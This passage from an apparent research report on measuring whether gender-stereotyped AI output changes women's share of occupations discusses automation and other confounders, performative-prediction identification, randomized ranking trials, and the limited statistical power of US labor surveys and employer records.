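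Common Crawl is an imperfect substitute because developers filter it. Two companies could start with the same archive and keep different pages, and a filter can change how occupations are represented without mentioning them, as happened with OpenAI's image filters. Without access to the filter, a researcher can't tell whether women became rarer in the source material or only in the part the developer kept.

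Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text that a model generates for training. This text may never appear on a public website, so even a perfect estimate of AI text on the web would miss it. Open models are affected too. For example, the most heavily trained version of OLMo 7B was trained partly on preference data distilled from other models. A skew could pass this way from one company's model to another's even if neither company hired anyone or published anything online.

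Suppose a new commercial model portrays women as 45% of financial managers, compared with 50% for its predecessor. The workforce may have changed, the new corpus may contain more AI text, or the developer may have altered a filter or bought different synthetic examples. Someone with access only to the two models can't tell these explanations apart. The developer could help without releasing the corpus by publishing, for each version, how often gendered words occur near a fixed list of job titles. It would need to give separate counts by year of publication and for text it knows to be synthetic, since a single total would mix effects that return through changes in the workforce with those that return directly through AI text.

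## Separating the model's effect from other causes

If women's share of an occupation falls after employers and students start using AI, biased output is only one possible cause. The strongest rival explanation is automation. A firm may stop hiring junior bookkeepers because software now does their work, regardless of any stereotypes about who suits the job. Automation is hard to separate from the effect of stereotypes because both spread with the same models, at about the same time and often in the same occupations.

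### How automation changes women's share

AI can lower women's share of a broad group of workers by shrinking the occupations that mostly employ women. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues studied payroll records for the whole Swedish workforce and found that 82% of payroll administrators are women and about 80% of software developers are men. If a group had 1,000 people in each of these jobs, women would make up 51% of it. If AI then halved the number of payroll administrators, women's share of the group would fall to 41%, even though their share of each occupation stayed the same.

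Researchers can avoid this mistake by measuring women's share within detailed occupations. But automation can change that share too if it affects some workers in an occupation more than others. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyzed US payroll records from ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones, with no comparable gap among experienced workers.

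Suppose an occupation has 800 experienced workers, 35% of them women, and 200 young workers, half of them women. Women hold 38% of the jobs. If automation reduces the number of young workers by 19%, women's share falls to 37.5%. This drop of about half a point is more than twice the 0.19-point drop that the biased screening tool caused over five years in the earlier example.

"AI exposure" in these studies means the extent to which AI could do or help with an occupation's tasks. This differs from exposure to a model's output. A carpenter may see many generated pictures of carpenters, although AI can do little carpentry work.

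### Women's and men's job growth since ChatGPT

In an October 2026 analysis, Pew Research Center compared employment in 2017–19 and 2023–26. It scored 480 occupations for task exposure, from 0 (least exposed) to 3.5 (most exposed). With each additional point, men's employment grew by 6.3% and women's by 0.2%. The last column of the table, calculated from Pew's figures, shows how this would affect an occupation that started with equal numbers of women and men.

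| Task exposure score | Change in men's employment | Change in women's employment | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.9% | −0.1% | 51.2% |
| 3.5 | +17.8% | +0.5% | 46.0% |

A fall of four percentage points in women's share would be a large change in a national workforce. Financial managers score 3.20, close to the top of the scale, and image models tend to show them as white men, so a fall in women's share of that job would fit both explanations.

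Pew's average may not apply to financial managers, because many of them have degrees. Among workers with a bachelor's degree, neither men's nor women's employment changed significantly as task exposure rose. The gap between men and women was widest among workers with no more than a high school diploma, where each additional point of exposure was associated with 8.8% growth in men's employment and a 9.5% fall in women's. Few of these men work in highly exposed occupations, so their fast job growth there involves relatively few people.

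Pew cautions that other changes between the two periods may have affected employment. The comparison also skips 2020 to 2022, so it can't show whether the gap opened before or after ChatGPT's release. Automation alone would not explain why men's employment grew fastest in the most exposed occupations.

The gender figures in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which uses ADP payroll data, suggest that much of the difference between women and men comes from the jobs they already held. Among workers aged 22 to 25, 43.8% of women were in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 32.4% of men. The table gives annual employment growth for the same age group.

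| Occupations | Women, since November 2022 | Men, since November 2022 | Women, past year | Men, past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −2.5% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Least exposed fifth | +1.3% | +2.7% | −3.6% | +1.1% |

If automation had caused women's slower growth within each group, the gap between men's and women's growth rates should be much wider in the most exposed jobs. Since November 2022 it has been only slightly wider there, at 2.0 percentage points a year compared with 1.4 in the least exposed jobs. Over the past year it was wider in the least exposed jobs. If women and men started in equal numbers, three and a half years of growth at the rates since November 2022 would bring women's share to about 48.2% in the most exposed group and 48.8% in the least exposed.

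Even these differences may not exist within any single occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that, in the least exposed group, men mostly do manual labor while women work in cleaning and health care. If cleaning jobs grew more slowly than construction jobs, women's employment would grow more slowly than men's even if employers treated them alike.

The headline of Lichtenberg's (2026) *Fortune* article, *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, says AI "isn't the main culprit". That is a reasonable conclusion about automation but too broad for AI in general, because the Stanford data rank occupations by the tasks AI could do and don't record which employers use it to screen applicants. A screening model with a general bias against women could produce a similar gap at every level of task exposure, as could many causes unrelated to AI.

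In Sweden, Lodefalk and colleagues found that young women's employment in highly exposed occupations fell by about 1.6%, compared with 0.7% for young men. They attribute about two fifths of that gap to differences in the jobs women and men held. They are cautious about the rest because the less exposed jobs used as the comparison for young men were also shrinking. Women remained about 54% of young workers in the most exposed occupations, so automation can reduce employment without much changing the proportion of women.

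### The opposite pattern before chatbots

Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier generation of AI in 16 countries from 2011 to 2019 in *AI and Women's Employment in Europe*. Moving an occupation up 10 percentiles in task exposure to AI was associated with a rise of 2.2% or 2.9% in its female employment share, depending on how they measured exposure.

That share is the number of women in an occupation divided by the total number of people employed in the country, so it can rise because the occupation grows. But the estimates for women were about double those for women and men together, which suggests that women's share within exposed occupations rose as well. The association was stronger in countries where women's education had improved faster relative to men's, so education may explain part of it.

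Women's share of exposed European occupations rose until 2019, too early for chatbots to have caused the change. If the rise had continued after 2022, a researcher who looked only at the later years might have credited it to ChatGPT. Pew's results for the United States go in the opposite direction, so researchers can't assume that automation always lowers women's share, or subtract a standard amount to account for it.

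### Other changes in the same years

When a researcher studies whether AI output lowers women's share of occupations that models portray as male, several other changes could distort the result.

| Other change | Effect on women's share | Error if the researcher ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run desegregation | Raises it in male-dominated occupations | Understates harm from AI output |
| Recovery from the pandemic | Raises it where women had left and then returned | Understates harm |
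| Remote work that helps women stay in a job | Raises it | Understates harm |
| Remote work that leads employers to hire fewer beginners | Lowers it where many beginners are women | Overstates harm |
| New diversity programs | Raises it | Understates harm |
| End of diversity programs | Lowers it | Overstates harm |

Women have been entering male-dominated work for decades. *Pre-AI Sorting, Post-AI Inequality* (Gardberg, Heyman and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier automation contributed to this because women were more likely than men to move into high-skill, high-wage occupations. The shift also extends to manual sectors. ZipRecruiter's *Record-High Women's Employment Meets the AI Stress Test* reports that employment in transportation, warehousing and utilities has risen by 67% since 2019 among women aged 24 and under, compared with 9.3% among young men. Suppose women's share of truck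 drivers would have risen by 2 percentage points without AI, but biased advertisements cut the rise to 1 point. A before-and-after comparison would show the 1-point rise but not the 1 point lost to the advertisements.

The pandemic makes the choice of starting year important. In the payroll data, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. Roughly 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier boom. A study that began in mid-2020 and attributed the whole fall to AI would count those 13 points as AI's effect. Because young women hold more of the exposed jobs, the same mistake would exaggerate AI's effect on their employment.

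Researchers disagree about whether remote work explains the fall in junior hiring in AI-exposed jobs. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes a study by Lambert and Schindler in which it did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment in exposed jobs still fell after accounting for remote work, and that the pattern appeared even in jobs people can't do from home. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payrolls. Lichtenberg reports that women more often have white-collar jobs that suit both remote work and AI. This makes the two causes especially hard to separate for women.

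An employer's diversity policy can change in the same year as its software. Suppose an engineering firm ends a recruitment program that had raised women's share of its hires by 3 points, and at the same time adopts an AI ranker that has no effect. In a before-and-after comparison, the ranker would appear to have caused the 3-point fall. Comparing the firm with firms that didn't adopt AI would help only if those firms were equally likely to end such programs.

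The effects of higher interest rates can also be mistaken for effects of AI. Sweden's central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Job advertisements in highly exposed occupations then fell by about 12% relative to others, and Lodefalk and colleagues found no clear additional fall after the release. In the US payroll data, by contrast, adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed the estimated fall in young workers' employment.

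Men might also gain ground if they used AI more at work and became more productive. Gardberg and colleagues cite several studies in which women were less likely to adopt generative AI. But in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, Pew Research Center found that women and men were equally likely to use chatbots. That makes unequal use a weaker explanation for recent changes, but it doesn't rule out an earlier gap or a difference in how women and men use AI for their jobs.

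Adding a control can make an estimate worse if it removes part of the effect being measured. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the estimated fall for young workers in the most exposed jobs shrank from about 18% to 9%. The smaller figure is better if education stands for a separate cause, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI replaces the knowledge that colleges teach, the control removes part of AI's own effect. Similarly, a hiring study that controlled for the number of female applicants would remove any effect that AI-written advertisements had on who applied.

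### Output that follows the workforce

Models learn from descriptions of real workers, so their output can correlate with the workforce even if it influences no one. This reverse causation usually makes the output look more influential than it is.

A model's output can predict later employment without affecting it. Suppose women make up 40% of two occupations in 2023, and their share has been rising by 1 percentage point a year in one and falling by 1 point a year in the other. Journalists write about women entering the first occupation and leaving the second, and a model trained on these articles shows women as 45% of workers in the first and 35% in the second. If both trends continue, the workforce will match the model's output in 2028. A researcher who controlled only for the 2023 share would find that the output predicted the change perfectly, even though the model didn't cause it.

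Controlling for each occupation's earlier trend would help in this case, but it wouldn't if the trend changed for a reason that writers noticed before the change appeared in labor statistics, such as a new training course for women.

Reverse causation can affect comparisons between employers too. A firm where women often quit has more vacancies to fill, and so more reason to buy screening software. The fall in its share of women would then have led the firm to adopt the software, rather than resulting from its use.

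A closed loop makes the model's effect harder to isolate because the model's output must also respond to the workforce. Evidence of that response supports one link in the loop, but the response alone could make output and employment move together, even if the other links were missing. The century-long correlation between text and census figures is ambiguous for the same reason. It is therefore better to study changes in output that the workforce did not cause, such as OLMo 3's shift toward women during post-training. If employment had later followed that shift, reverse causation would be a poor explanation.

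### What recorded predictions can reveal

An employer's records might seem to offer a way round these problems, since they can contain every resume, every score and every hiring decision. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that even unlimited records of this kind may not be enough. They describe an outcome as

Y = g(X, Ŷ) + noise,

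where X is a person's recorded features, Ŷ is the model's prediction and Y is what happens afterwards. The aim is to learn what would happen to a person with given features if someone changed the prediction and nothing else. If the features fully determine the prediction, and the prediction really affects the outcome, the data can't identify this effect without further conditions. Two people with the same features always received the same prediction, so the records never show one of them with a different score.

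Suppose a resume ranker gives 2 points for each year of experience. In the employer's records, each additional year raises an applicant's chance of an interview by 3 percentage points. Recruiters might value the experience itself, or they might be following the score.

| Direct effect of a year's experience, in points | Effect of each point of score | Total effect of a year with this ranker | Total if a new ranker gives 1 point a year |
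|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

All three explanations fit the records equally well, and data on more applicants would not help the employer choose between them. They differ only in what would happen with a different ranker, which is what the employer needs to know. The same problem arises if the ranker takes 5 points off every woman's score. The employer could see from the records that women got fewer interviews than men with the same experience, but not whether the score or the recruiters' own preferences caused the gap.

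In a simulation based on census income data, adding the prediction as an input in such a case made forecasts for a new model worse than leaving it out. But when predictions affect outcomes, leaving them out also causes an error, which grows with the square of the difference between the old and new models' predictions.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give three conditions, any one of which can make the effect identifiable if the records include the predictions.

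1. Predictions vary at random. If the ranker adds a random number to each score, applicants with the same resume will receive different scores, and the employer can compare them. The results apply only to scores that an applicant had some chance of receiving. Random changes of up to 3 points can't show what would happen if someone moved from last place to first.
2. The model is more complex than the direct relationship between features and outcome. Suppose recruiters' own interest rises in a straight line with experience, but the ranker's score rises quickly at first and then levels off. If interview rates level off in the same way, the score must be responsible. The researcher can then estimate what a point of score is worth. If it is worth 1 percentage point, a 5-point penalty lowers a woman's chance of an interview by 5 percentage points.
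3. Predictions fall into separate categories. Suppose the ranker recommends everyone who scores at least 70. Applicants with 69 and 71 points are similar, but only one gets a recommendation, so a jump in interview rates at 70 measures its effect. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

The random variation provides the most convincing evidence because an employer can create it deliberately. The argument from complexity works only if the direct effect and the score's effect add together and the researcher knows the form of the direct effect. Recruiters may themselves think that a fifth year of experience matters more than a fifteenth, in which case the curve in interview rates doesn't show that the score affected their decisions. A cutoff requires weaker assumptions when the researcher studies only applicants close to it, but extending the result to everyone else again requires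 the effects to add together.

All of this also depends on three simplifying assumptions about how predictions work. The records must contain every feature that affects both the score and the outcome. The ranker must not change who applies, although Avery and colleagues found that just announcing AI evaluation can change this. One person's score must not affect another person's outcome, but moving one applicant up a ranking moves someone else down. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that changing one person's prediction doesn't have the same effect as giving everyone a new model when there are such spillovers.

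### Assigning rankings at random

With a randomized test, researchers don't have to find the right conditions in old records. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. Highly ranked applicants normally differ from low-ranked ones in many ways, but random assignment makes the two groups similar on average. Interest rates, remote work and diversity policy would affect both groups alike.

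For a yes-or-no outcome and the usual 5% significance level, their formula for the number of people needed in each group is equivalent to

N = 3.84 × 2p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the average success rate of the two groups and d is the difference between them. If a high rank gives applicants a 10% chance of being hired and a low rank gives them 8%, N is about 1,600. A study of that size would detect the difference only about half the time. An 80% chance would take about 3,200 people in each group, and if the rates were 10% and 9.5%, it would take about 55,000. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the available sample.

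The test assumes that a prediction affects everyone equally. This is a poor assumption for occupational bias, because a high rank might help men more than women. Researchers would need to analyze women and men separately, with a larger sample.

Giving unqualified applicants a high rank at random would be unfair and would annoy recruiters, so a more practical trial would remove them first. Recruiters would see the remaining applicants in the model's order at a randomly chosen half of the vacancies, and in random order at the other half. Comparing women's share of hires between the two halves would measure the effect of the ranking. Assigning whole vacancies rather than individual applicants would account for competition between applicants for the same job. Adding a third set of vacancies, where recruiters used their normal process, would show the effect of introducing the tool. The trial still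 couldn't show whether rejected applicants found the same work elsewhere.

### Patterns that could point to stereotypes

Without a randomized trial, researchers can look for changes that biased output would cause but automation would not. The most useful comparison may be between employers whose models have opposite biases. In Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's audit, Qwen mostly chose men and Gemma mostly chose women. If similar employers used these models only to screen applicants, automation would change their workforces in similar ways, while biased screening would raise women's share of the workforce at employers using Gemma and lower it at those using Qwen. But employers choose their own software, and those that chose Gemma might already have been trying to recruit more women.

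Another comparison uses occupations with similar task exposure and opposite gender stereotypes. Pew gives truck drivers an exposure score of 0.49 and maids and housekeepers 0.59, so automation should have little effect on either. If stereotypes were spreading through AI output, women's share should fall among truck drivers and rise among maids, relative to earlier trends. Pew found that women's employment grew faster than men's in the least exposed occupations, many of which are male-dominated. This doesn't suggest a large effect, but long-run desegregation could be offsetting a smaller one, and people looking for these jobs may see little AI output.

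A third test is to study employers that use AI for hiring but not for the work itself. For example, a hotel might use a model to rank applicants for cleaning jobs while people still do all the cleaning. If the model is biased, the hotel's mix of new cleaners should change even though the number of jobs doesn't. A design studio that generates images with AI but hires without it should see a change in its number of jobs but not in its mix of new hires. But a hotel that adopts AI screening may change its wages or advertisements at the same time. Its applicants may also change if people who lose clerical jobs to AI start looking for hotel work.

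Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the fall in young workers' employment came mainly from reduced hiring, which is also how biased screening changes a workforce. Checking whether a workforce changed through hiring or layoffs therefore would not help separate biased screening from automation. How people use AI is more informative. In the payroll data, young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly delegated tasks to the chatbot Claude, but not where they mostly worked alongside it. If women's share fell equally in both kinds of occupation, automation would be a less likely cause. However, Claude's users may not represent everyone who uses AI, and the same occupation can involve both kinds of use.

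Surveying students' beliefs before they apply for courses could provide earlier evidence of whether generated pictures or automation is discouraging women from becoming engineers. If the pictures are, people who see more of them should come to think that fewer engineers are women. If automation is, women should instead expect fewer engineering jobs. Beliefs about who does a job can also change because the workforce has changed, so the survey would have to begin before any such shift. Some students would also change their beliefs without changing their plans.

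## How small a shift labor statistics can detect

Researchers have to detect a change in an occupation's composition before they can explain it. In the invented hiring example, a biased screening tool lowered women's share of the occupation by only 0.19 percentage points in five years because staff turnover was slow. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the source of the official US figures, interviews far too few people in any one occupation to show a fall that small. In most occupations, it could easily miss a fall twenty times as large.

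### The minimum detectable effect

Suppose a survey interviews n people in an occupation, and the share of women is p. If the survey picked people at random, the variance of that share, which measures how much it differs from sample to sample by chance, would be p(1 − p)/n. Real surveys interview people from the same households and neighborhoods, who tend to be alike, and give some answers more weight than others. Both practices make the estimate less precise, so statisticians multiply the variance by a design effect, D. If D is 1.5, 1,500 respondents provide about as much information as 1,000 people picked at random.

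A researcher measures a change by subtracting the earlier share from the later one. If the two samples are independent and the same size, the variances of the two shares add, so the standard error of the change is √(2 × D × p(1 − p)/n).

A two-sided test at the 5% level, which looks for rises as well as falls, counts a change as significant only if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true change of exactly that size would pass the test only half the time, because chance makes the estimate too small as often as too large. Raising the probability to 80% takes another 0.84 standard errors. The two numbers add up to 2.8, so

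minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2 × D × p(1 − p)/n).

For an occupation with 25% women, 1,000 respondents in each period and a D of 1.5, the smallest change the survey could reliably detect is about 6.6 percentage points, such as a fall in women's share from 25% to about 18%. The 0.19-point fall amounts to about two women among the 1,000 respondents.

The table uses the same formula to give the sample needed to detect falls of different sizes, still with 25% women and a D of 1.5. The last column assumes that each respondent represents about 3,500 people, a figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026).

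| Fall in women's share, in points | Respondents needed in each period | Workers an occupation would need for one month's CPS to include that many |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,800 | 6.2 million |
| 2 | 11,000 | 39 million |
| 1 | 44,000 | 154 million |
| 0.19 | 1.2 million | 4.3 billion |

The United States had about 163 million employed people in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. An occupation would have to employ nearly all of them for a comparison of two months of the CPS to detect a 1-point fall. It would have to employ more than half the world's population for the same comparison to detect the 0.19-point fall.

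Even these samples would show only that the share had changed. Difference-in-differences also subtracts the change in a comparison group, which has its own sampling error. With four equally large samples instead of two, the 2 in the formula becomes a 4, and each sample needs 2.4 million respondents.

A researcher could get a stronger signal by looking only at people hired since the tool arrived, among whom women's share fell by 0.47 points. Detecting that drop would take about 200,000 recent hires in each period. Recent hires would make up 41% of the workforce after five years, so the survey would need about 490,000 respondents in the occupation instead of 1.2 million. But the CPS asks about job tenure only in occasional supplements, and someone who is new to an employer may have done the same job elsewhere for years.

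### Software developers and registered nurses

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* gives the official estimates for real occupations. Dividing its numbers of workers by 3,500 gives a rough count of the respondents behind each figure.

| | Software developers | Registered nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in 2025 | 2,254,000 | 3,528,000 |
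| Women's share | 20.3% | 87.3% |
| Respondents in one month, roughly | 640 | 1,010 |
| Minimum detectable effect between two months | 7.7 points | 5.1 points |
| Minimum detectable effect between two years | 4.2 points | 2.8 points |

These are two of the largest occupations in the country. The figure is lower for nurses partly because the CPS samples more of them, and partly because p(1 − p) shrinks as the gender split moves away from even.

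A year of CPS data helps less than twelve separate monthly samples would, because it reaches only about 3.4 times as many households as one month does. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CPS Response Rates* explains that the survey interviews each household eight times over 16 months, with an eight-month break in the middle. Asking the same nurse about her job four months in a row adds little, because her answer will rarely change.

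The repeated interviews help with comparisons between neighboring periods. About half the households in the survey in one month should still be in it a year later, and comparing the same people removes some of the chance variation. The formula therefore overstates the chance variation in these comparisons. It does fit a comparison over five years, because no household stays in the survey that long.

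In smaller occupations, the published shares can be visibly wrong. Women's published share in 2025 was 0.0% among 121,000 brickmasons, blockmasons and stonemasons, and 100.0% among 113,000 skincare specialists. Each figure comes from only 30 to 35 respondents a month, so the sample could easily have missed a few female bricklayers. The bureau publishes no shares for occupations with fewer than about 50,000 workers, such as economists and landscape architects.

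Changes in racial makeup are even harder to detect. Black people made up 5.4% of software developers in 2025, or about 35 respondents a month. Their share would have to rise to almost 10% between two months for the CPS to detect the change reliably. The table also reports sex and race separately, so it has no figures for Black men or Black women in an occupation, although some hiring audits found that models treated the two groups very differently.

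### A survey that is losing precision

The CPS is becoming less sensitive. Its sample of 60,000 eligible households is the same size as in 1981, although the population it covers has grown by 61%. Over the past 15 years, its response rate has dropped from a little over 90% to a little under 70%. One respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago. For an occupation of constant size, that increase alone makes the minimum detectable effect about 29% larger.

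Falling response rates could also bias the results if the people who refuse differ from those who answer. *Federal Statistics* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that agency studies found limited effects on the accuracy of the household data. Those studies are reassuring about the unemployment rate, but less so about women's share of a single occupation, where a few dozen answers can determine the result.

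Recent breaks in the survey data complicate comparisons over time. A government shutdown stopped the October 2025 survey, so the annual figures for 2025 average 11 months. In January 2026, new population estimates lowered the estimated number of employed people by 1.4 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects*. Such an adjustment affects counts more than shares, but it would also shift women's share of an occupation if it changed the survey weights of women and men by different amounts.

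The next break may come in 2027, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau plan to let people answer online, though officials told GAO that limited funding could delay this. People may describe their work differently on a website than to an interviewer. To check, the agencies want to run a parallel survey of 45,000 households a month for about 18 months. With two months of data, it could detect a difference of 0.25 percentage points in the national unemployment rate. It would be far less sensitive to a difference in one occupation, so if women's share of an occupation changed after the switch, researchers might not be able to tell whether the workforce or the questionnaire caused the change.

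### What pooling occupations gains

If each occupation has too few respondents, researchers can pool occupations. A month of the CPS includes roughly 47,000 employed people. If women made up 25% of every occupation and their share fell by the same small amount in each, pooling all occupations would lower the minimum detectable effect to about 1 percentage point, and using a full year of interviews would lower it to about 0.5. That is less than a tenth of the minimum for one occupation with 1,000 respondents, but still almost three times the fall in the example. Pooling every occupation also leaves none for a comparison group.

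The researcher should average the changes in women's share within each occupation instead of calculating their share of the whole pool, which would also depend on which occupations grew.

Pooling works best when the effects point the same way, and audits suggest they don't. If AI output lowered women's share by 0.19 points in 60 occupations and raised it by 0.19 points in 40, the average would fall by only 0.04 points. Detecting that would take 25 times as many respondents as detecting a 0.19-point fall in all 100 occupations.

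To keep effects in opposite directions from canceling, researchers can use an audit to predict the direction of the change in each occupation before looking at the employment data. They then reverse the sign of the change wherever the audit predicted a rise, so that effects in the predicted direction add up. Imperfect predictions still help. If the audit got the direction right in 80% of occupations, the average would be 0.11 points and the study would need about 2.8 times as many respondents as with perfect predictions.

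Shared shocks also limit how small a shift a study can detect. Sampling errors in different occupations are mostly independent, so they average out as the researcher adds occupations, but a recession or a change in childcare costs can affect women's share of many occupations at once. Suppose such shocks typically shift the average change by 0.3 points. Then the minimum detectable effect can't fall below 2.8 × 0.3, or about 0.8 points, however many people the survey interviews. A comparison group removes a shock only if the shock affects both groups equally.

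### Other records of who does which job

Several sources cover more workers than the CPS. Each lacks something that a study of occupational composition needs.

| Source | Size | Delay | Occupational detail | Demographic fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | 60,000 eligible households a month | Weeks | Detailed | Sex, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity |
| American Community Survey (ACS) | Public file covers about 1% of the population a year | Most of a year or more | Detailed | Sex, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity |
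| EEO-1 employer reports | About 110,000 employers a year | No collection yet for 2025 | 10 broad categories | Sex, race, ethnicity |
| ADP payroll records | 3.5 to 5 million workers a month | Weeks or months | Detailed, from job titles | Sex, age |
| US unemployment insurance records | About 97% of employment | Almost two years for some linked data | None in most states | Sex, age and race after linking |
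| Danish and Swedish registers | Nearly all workers | A year or more | Detailed | Sex, age and country of birth, but not race |

The ACS, a large yearly survey by the Census Bureau, is the most useful alternative for national figures. At 1% of the workforce, it would include about 22,500 software developers and 35,300 nurses. With the same D, the minimum detectable effect between two years would be about 1.3 points for developers and 0.9 for nurses, roughly a third of the figure for a year of the CPS. Local figures are much less precise, which matters for any study that compares towns or states. For one small population, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Sex by Occupation for the Civilian Employed Population 16 Years and Over* (2026) estimates 1,643 registered nurses, with a margin of error of 624.

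Payroll records can cover more workers and be available sooner. The ADP data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used cover 2% to 3% of US employment, which should be enough to detect a change of less than a percentage point in women's share of software developers. But employers choose whether to use ADP. If ADP gained several clients that employed many women, women's share in the data would rise even if no employer had changed its hiring. Following the same employers over time avoids this problem but reduces the sample size.

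A large sample doesn't help if the survey doesn't record occupation. Manning and Mance's *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics* describes the government's monthly payroll survey, which covers about 622,000 worksites. The survey classifies workers by industry, so a hospital's nurses, accountants and cleaners all count as hospital employees.

#### Employer reports to the EEOC

Since 1966, private employers with at least 100 workers have had to report the sex, race and ethnicity of their staff to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against job discrimination. Unlike a household survey, each of these EEO-1 reports describes a single employer, so a researcher with access could match it with data on whether that employer uses AI to screen applicants.

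The weakness of these reports is that they use only ten job categories, as Greene (2026) notes in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. Software developers and registered nurses both count as professionals. At 2025 employment levels, a 2-percentage-point fall in women's share of developers and a 1.3-percentage-point rise in their share of nurses would cancel out. Stereotyped output would produce this pattern, but the reports would show no change.

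Even this source may disappear, because the EEOC voted in July 2026 to propose ending the reports. EEOC (2026) argues that they conflict with the legal requirement to treat workers without regard to race or sex, and that they cost employers almost $275 million a year. On November 9 the agency sent a final rule to the White House for review. The requirement was technically still in force in early December, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026), but the EEOC had not opened a filing period for 2025 data. California, Illinois and Massachusetts have their own reporting rules, so researchers may still be able to study employers there.

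Data on applicants are also at risk. A separate proposal would end federal record-keeping rules for hiring tests and other selection procedures. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) explains that this change, together with the end of the EEO-1, could remove the main federal requirement to collect applicants' demographic data. Without those data, a researcher could see that an employer hired fewer women but not whether fewer women had applied.

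#### What a complete register could show

The most complete US records come from state unemployment insurance programs, but most states don't ask employers for each worker's occupation. Linking the records with demographic data also takes time. On November 5, 2026, the Census Bureau released a new edition of one of its linked employer-household products, and Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) reports that the new edition added data for 2024.

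If states did record occupations, they would have enough data to show the 0.47-point fall among new hires clearly. If employers replaced 10% of software developers each year, a register would record about 1.1 million new developers in five years. Comparing two such periods would give a minimum detectable effect of about 0.15 percentage points.

A complete register doesn't eliminate chance, because who applies and gets hired varies from year to year even if nothing about the process changes. In an occupation with 20,000 workers, 25% women and the same turnover, the minimum detectable effect for new hires over five years would be about 1.7 points. Denmark and Sweden have the right kind of data, but their populations are small, so many of their occupations are this size or smaller.

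### Errors and changes in occupation codes

All these calculations assume that people's occupations are recorded correctly. In the CPS, one person usually answers for the whole household, according to the U.S. Census Bureau, and staff then code each job from its description. A teenager who reports that his mother is "a cleaner" may not give them enough detail to tell whether she is a janitor or a maid.

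In 2025, women made up 36.2% of 2.3 million janitors and 86.4% of 1.4 million maids. If those were the true figures and coders wrongly counted 10% of maids as janitors, women's measured share of janitors would be 39.0%. A constant error rate would not create a false trend, but a rise from 10% to 11% would make women's share appear to grow by 0.27 percentage points. A small change in coding practice could therefore produce a larger shift than five years of the biased screening tool.

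Coding errors distort results more when researchers follow individuals over time. Suppose coders independently give the wrong occupation to 5% of people at each of two interviews. Almost 10% of the people who stayed in the same job would have at least one wrong code and could appear to have changed occupation. In an occupation with 10% real turnover, there could be about as many false newcomers as real ones, which would roughly halve any measured effect on new hires.

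Governments also revise the occupation codes. In January 2020, the CPS adopted the 2018 Standard Occupational Classification, which gave software testers their own category instead of counting them as software developers. In 2025 there were 72,000 testers, 50.6% of them women. Adding them back would raise women's share of developers from 20.3% to 21.2%. A researcher who compared 2019 with 2025 and ignored the revision could mistake that 0.9-point difference for an effect of AI. Researchers usually merge categories until they match in both periods, which loses detail. The next revision is planned for 2028, so studies that start now will probably have to deal with it too.

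### Testing hundreds of occupations

With so many occupations in the data, some will show statistically significant changes by chance. If a researcher tests 300 occupations at the 5% level and AI has affected none of them, about 15 will still appear to have changed. The researcher could easily pick out the changes that fit a stereotype, such as a fall in women's share of engineers, and find a plausible explanation for each.

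The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 300 tests, an estimate must be about 3.8 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, and the minimum detectable effect for an occupation with 1,000 respondents rises from 6.6 percentage points to about 10.9. Trying several age groups or starting years adds more tests, even if the researcher publishes only one result. A better approach is to test one prediction across all the occupations, such as whether women's share fell most in those where an earlier audit found the strongest bias toward men.

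Small samples also make statistically significant results misleading. With 1,000 respondents, an estimated change must be at least 4.6 points to be significant. If the true fall were 0.19 points, every significant estimate would be at least 24 times the true size, and about two in five would show a rise instead of a fall. A large change in one occupation's CPS figures is therefore more likely to be noise than the effect of a feedback loop.

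### What a null result can rule out

A nonsignificant result means only that the data are compatible with no change, and they may also be compatible with a large one. Suppose the CPS shows a 0.5-point fall in the share of women in an occupation with 1,000 respondents, 25% of them women. The 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 5.1 points to a rise of 4.1. Reporting this as "no effect of AI" would be a mistake, because the interval also includes a loss of about one in five of the women in the occupation.

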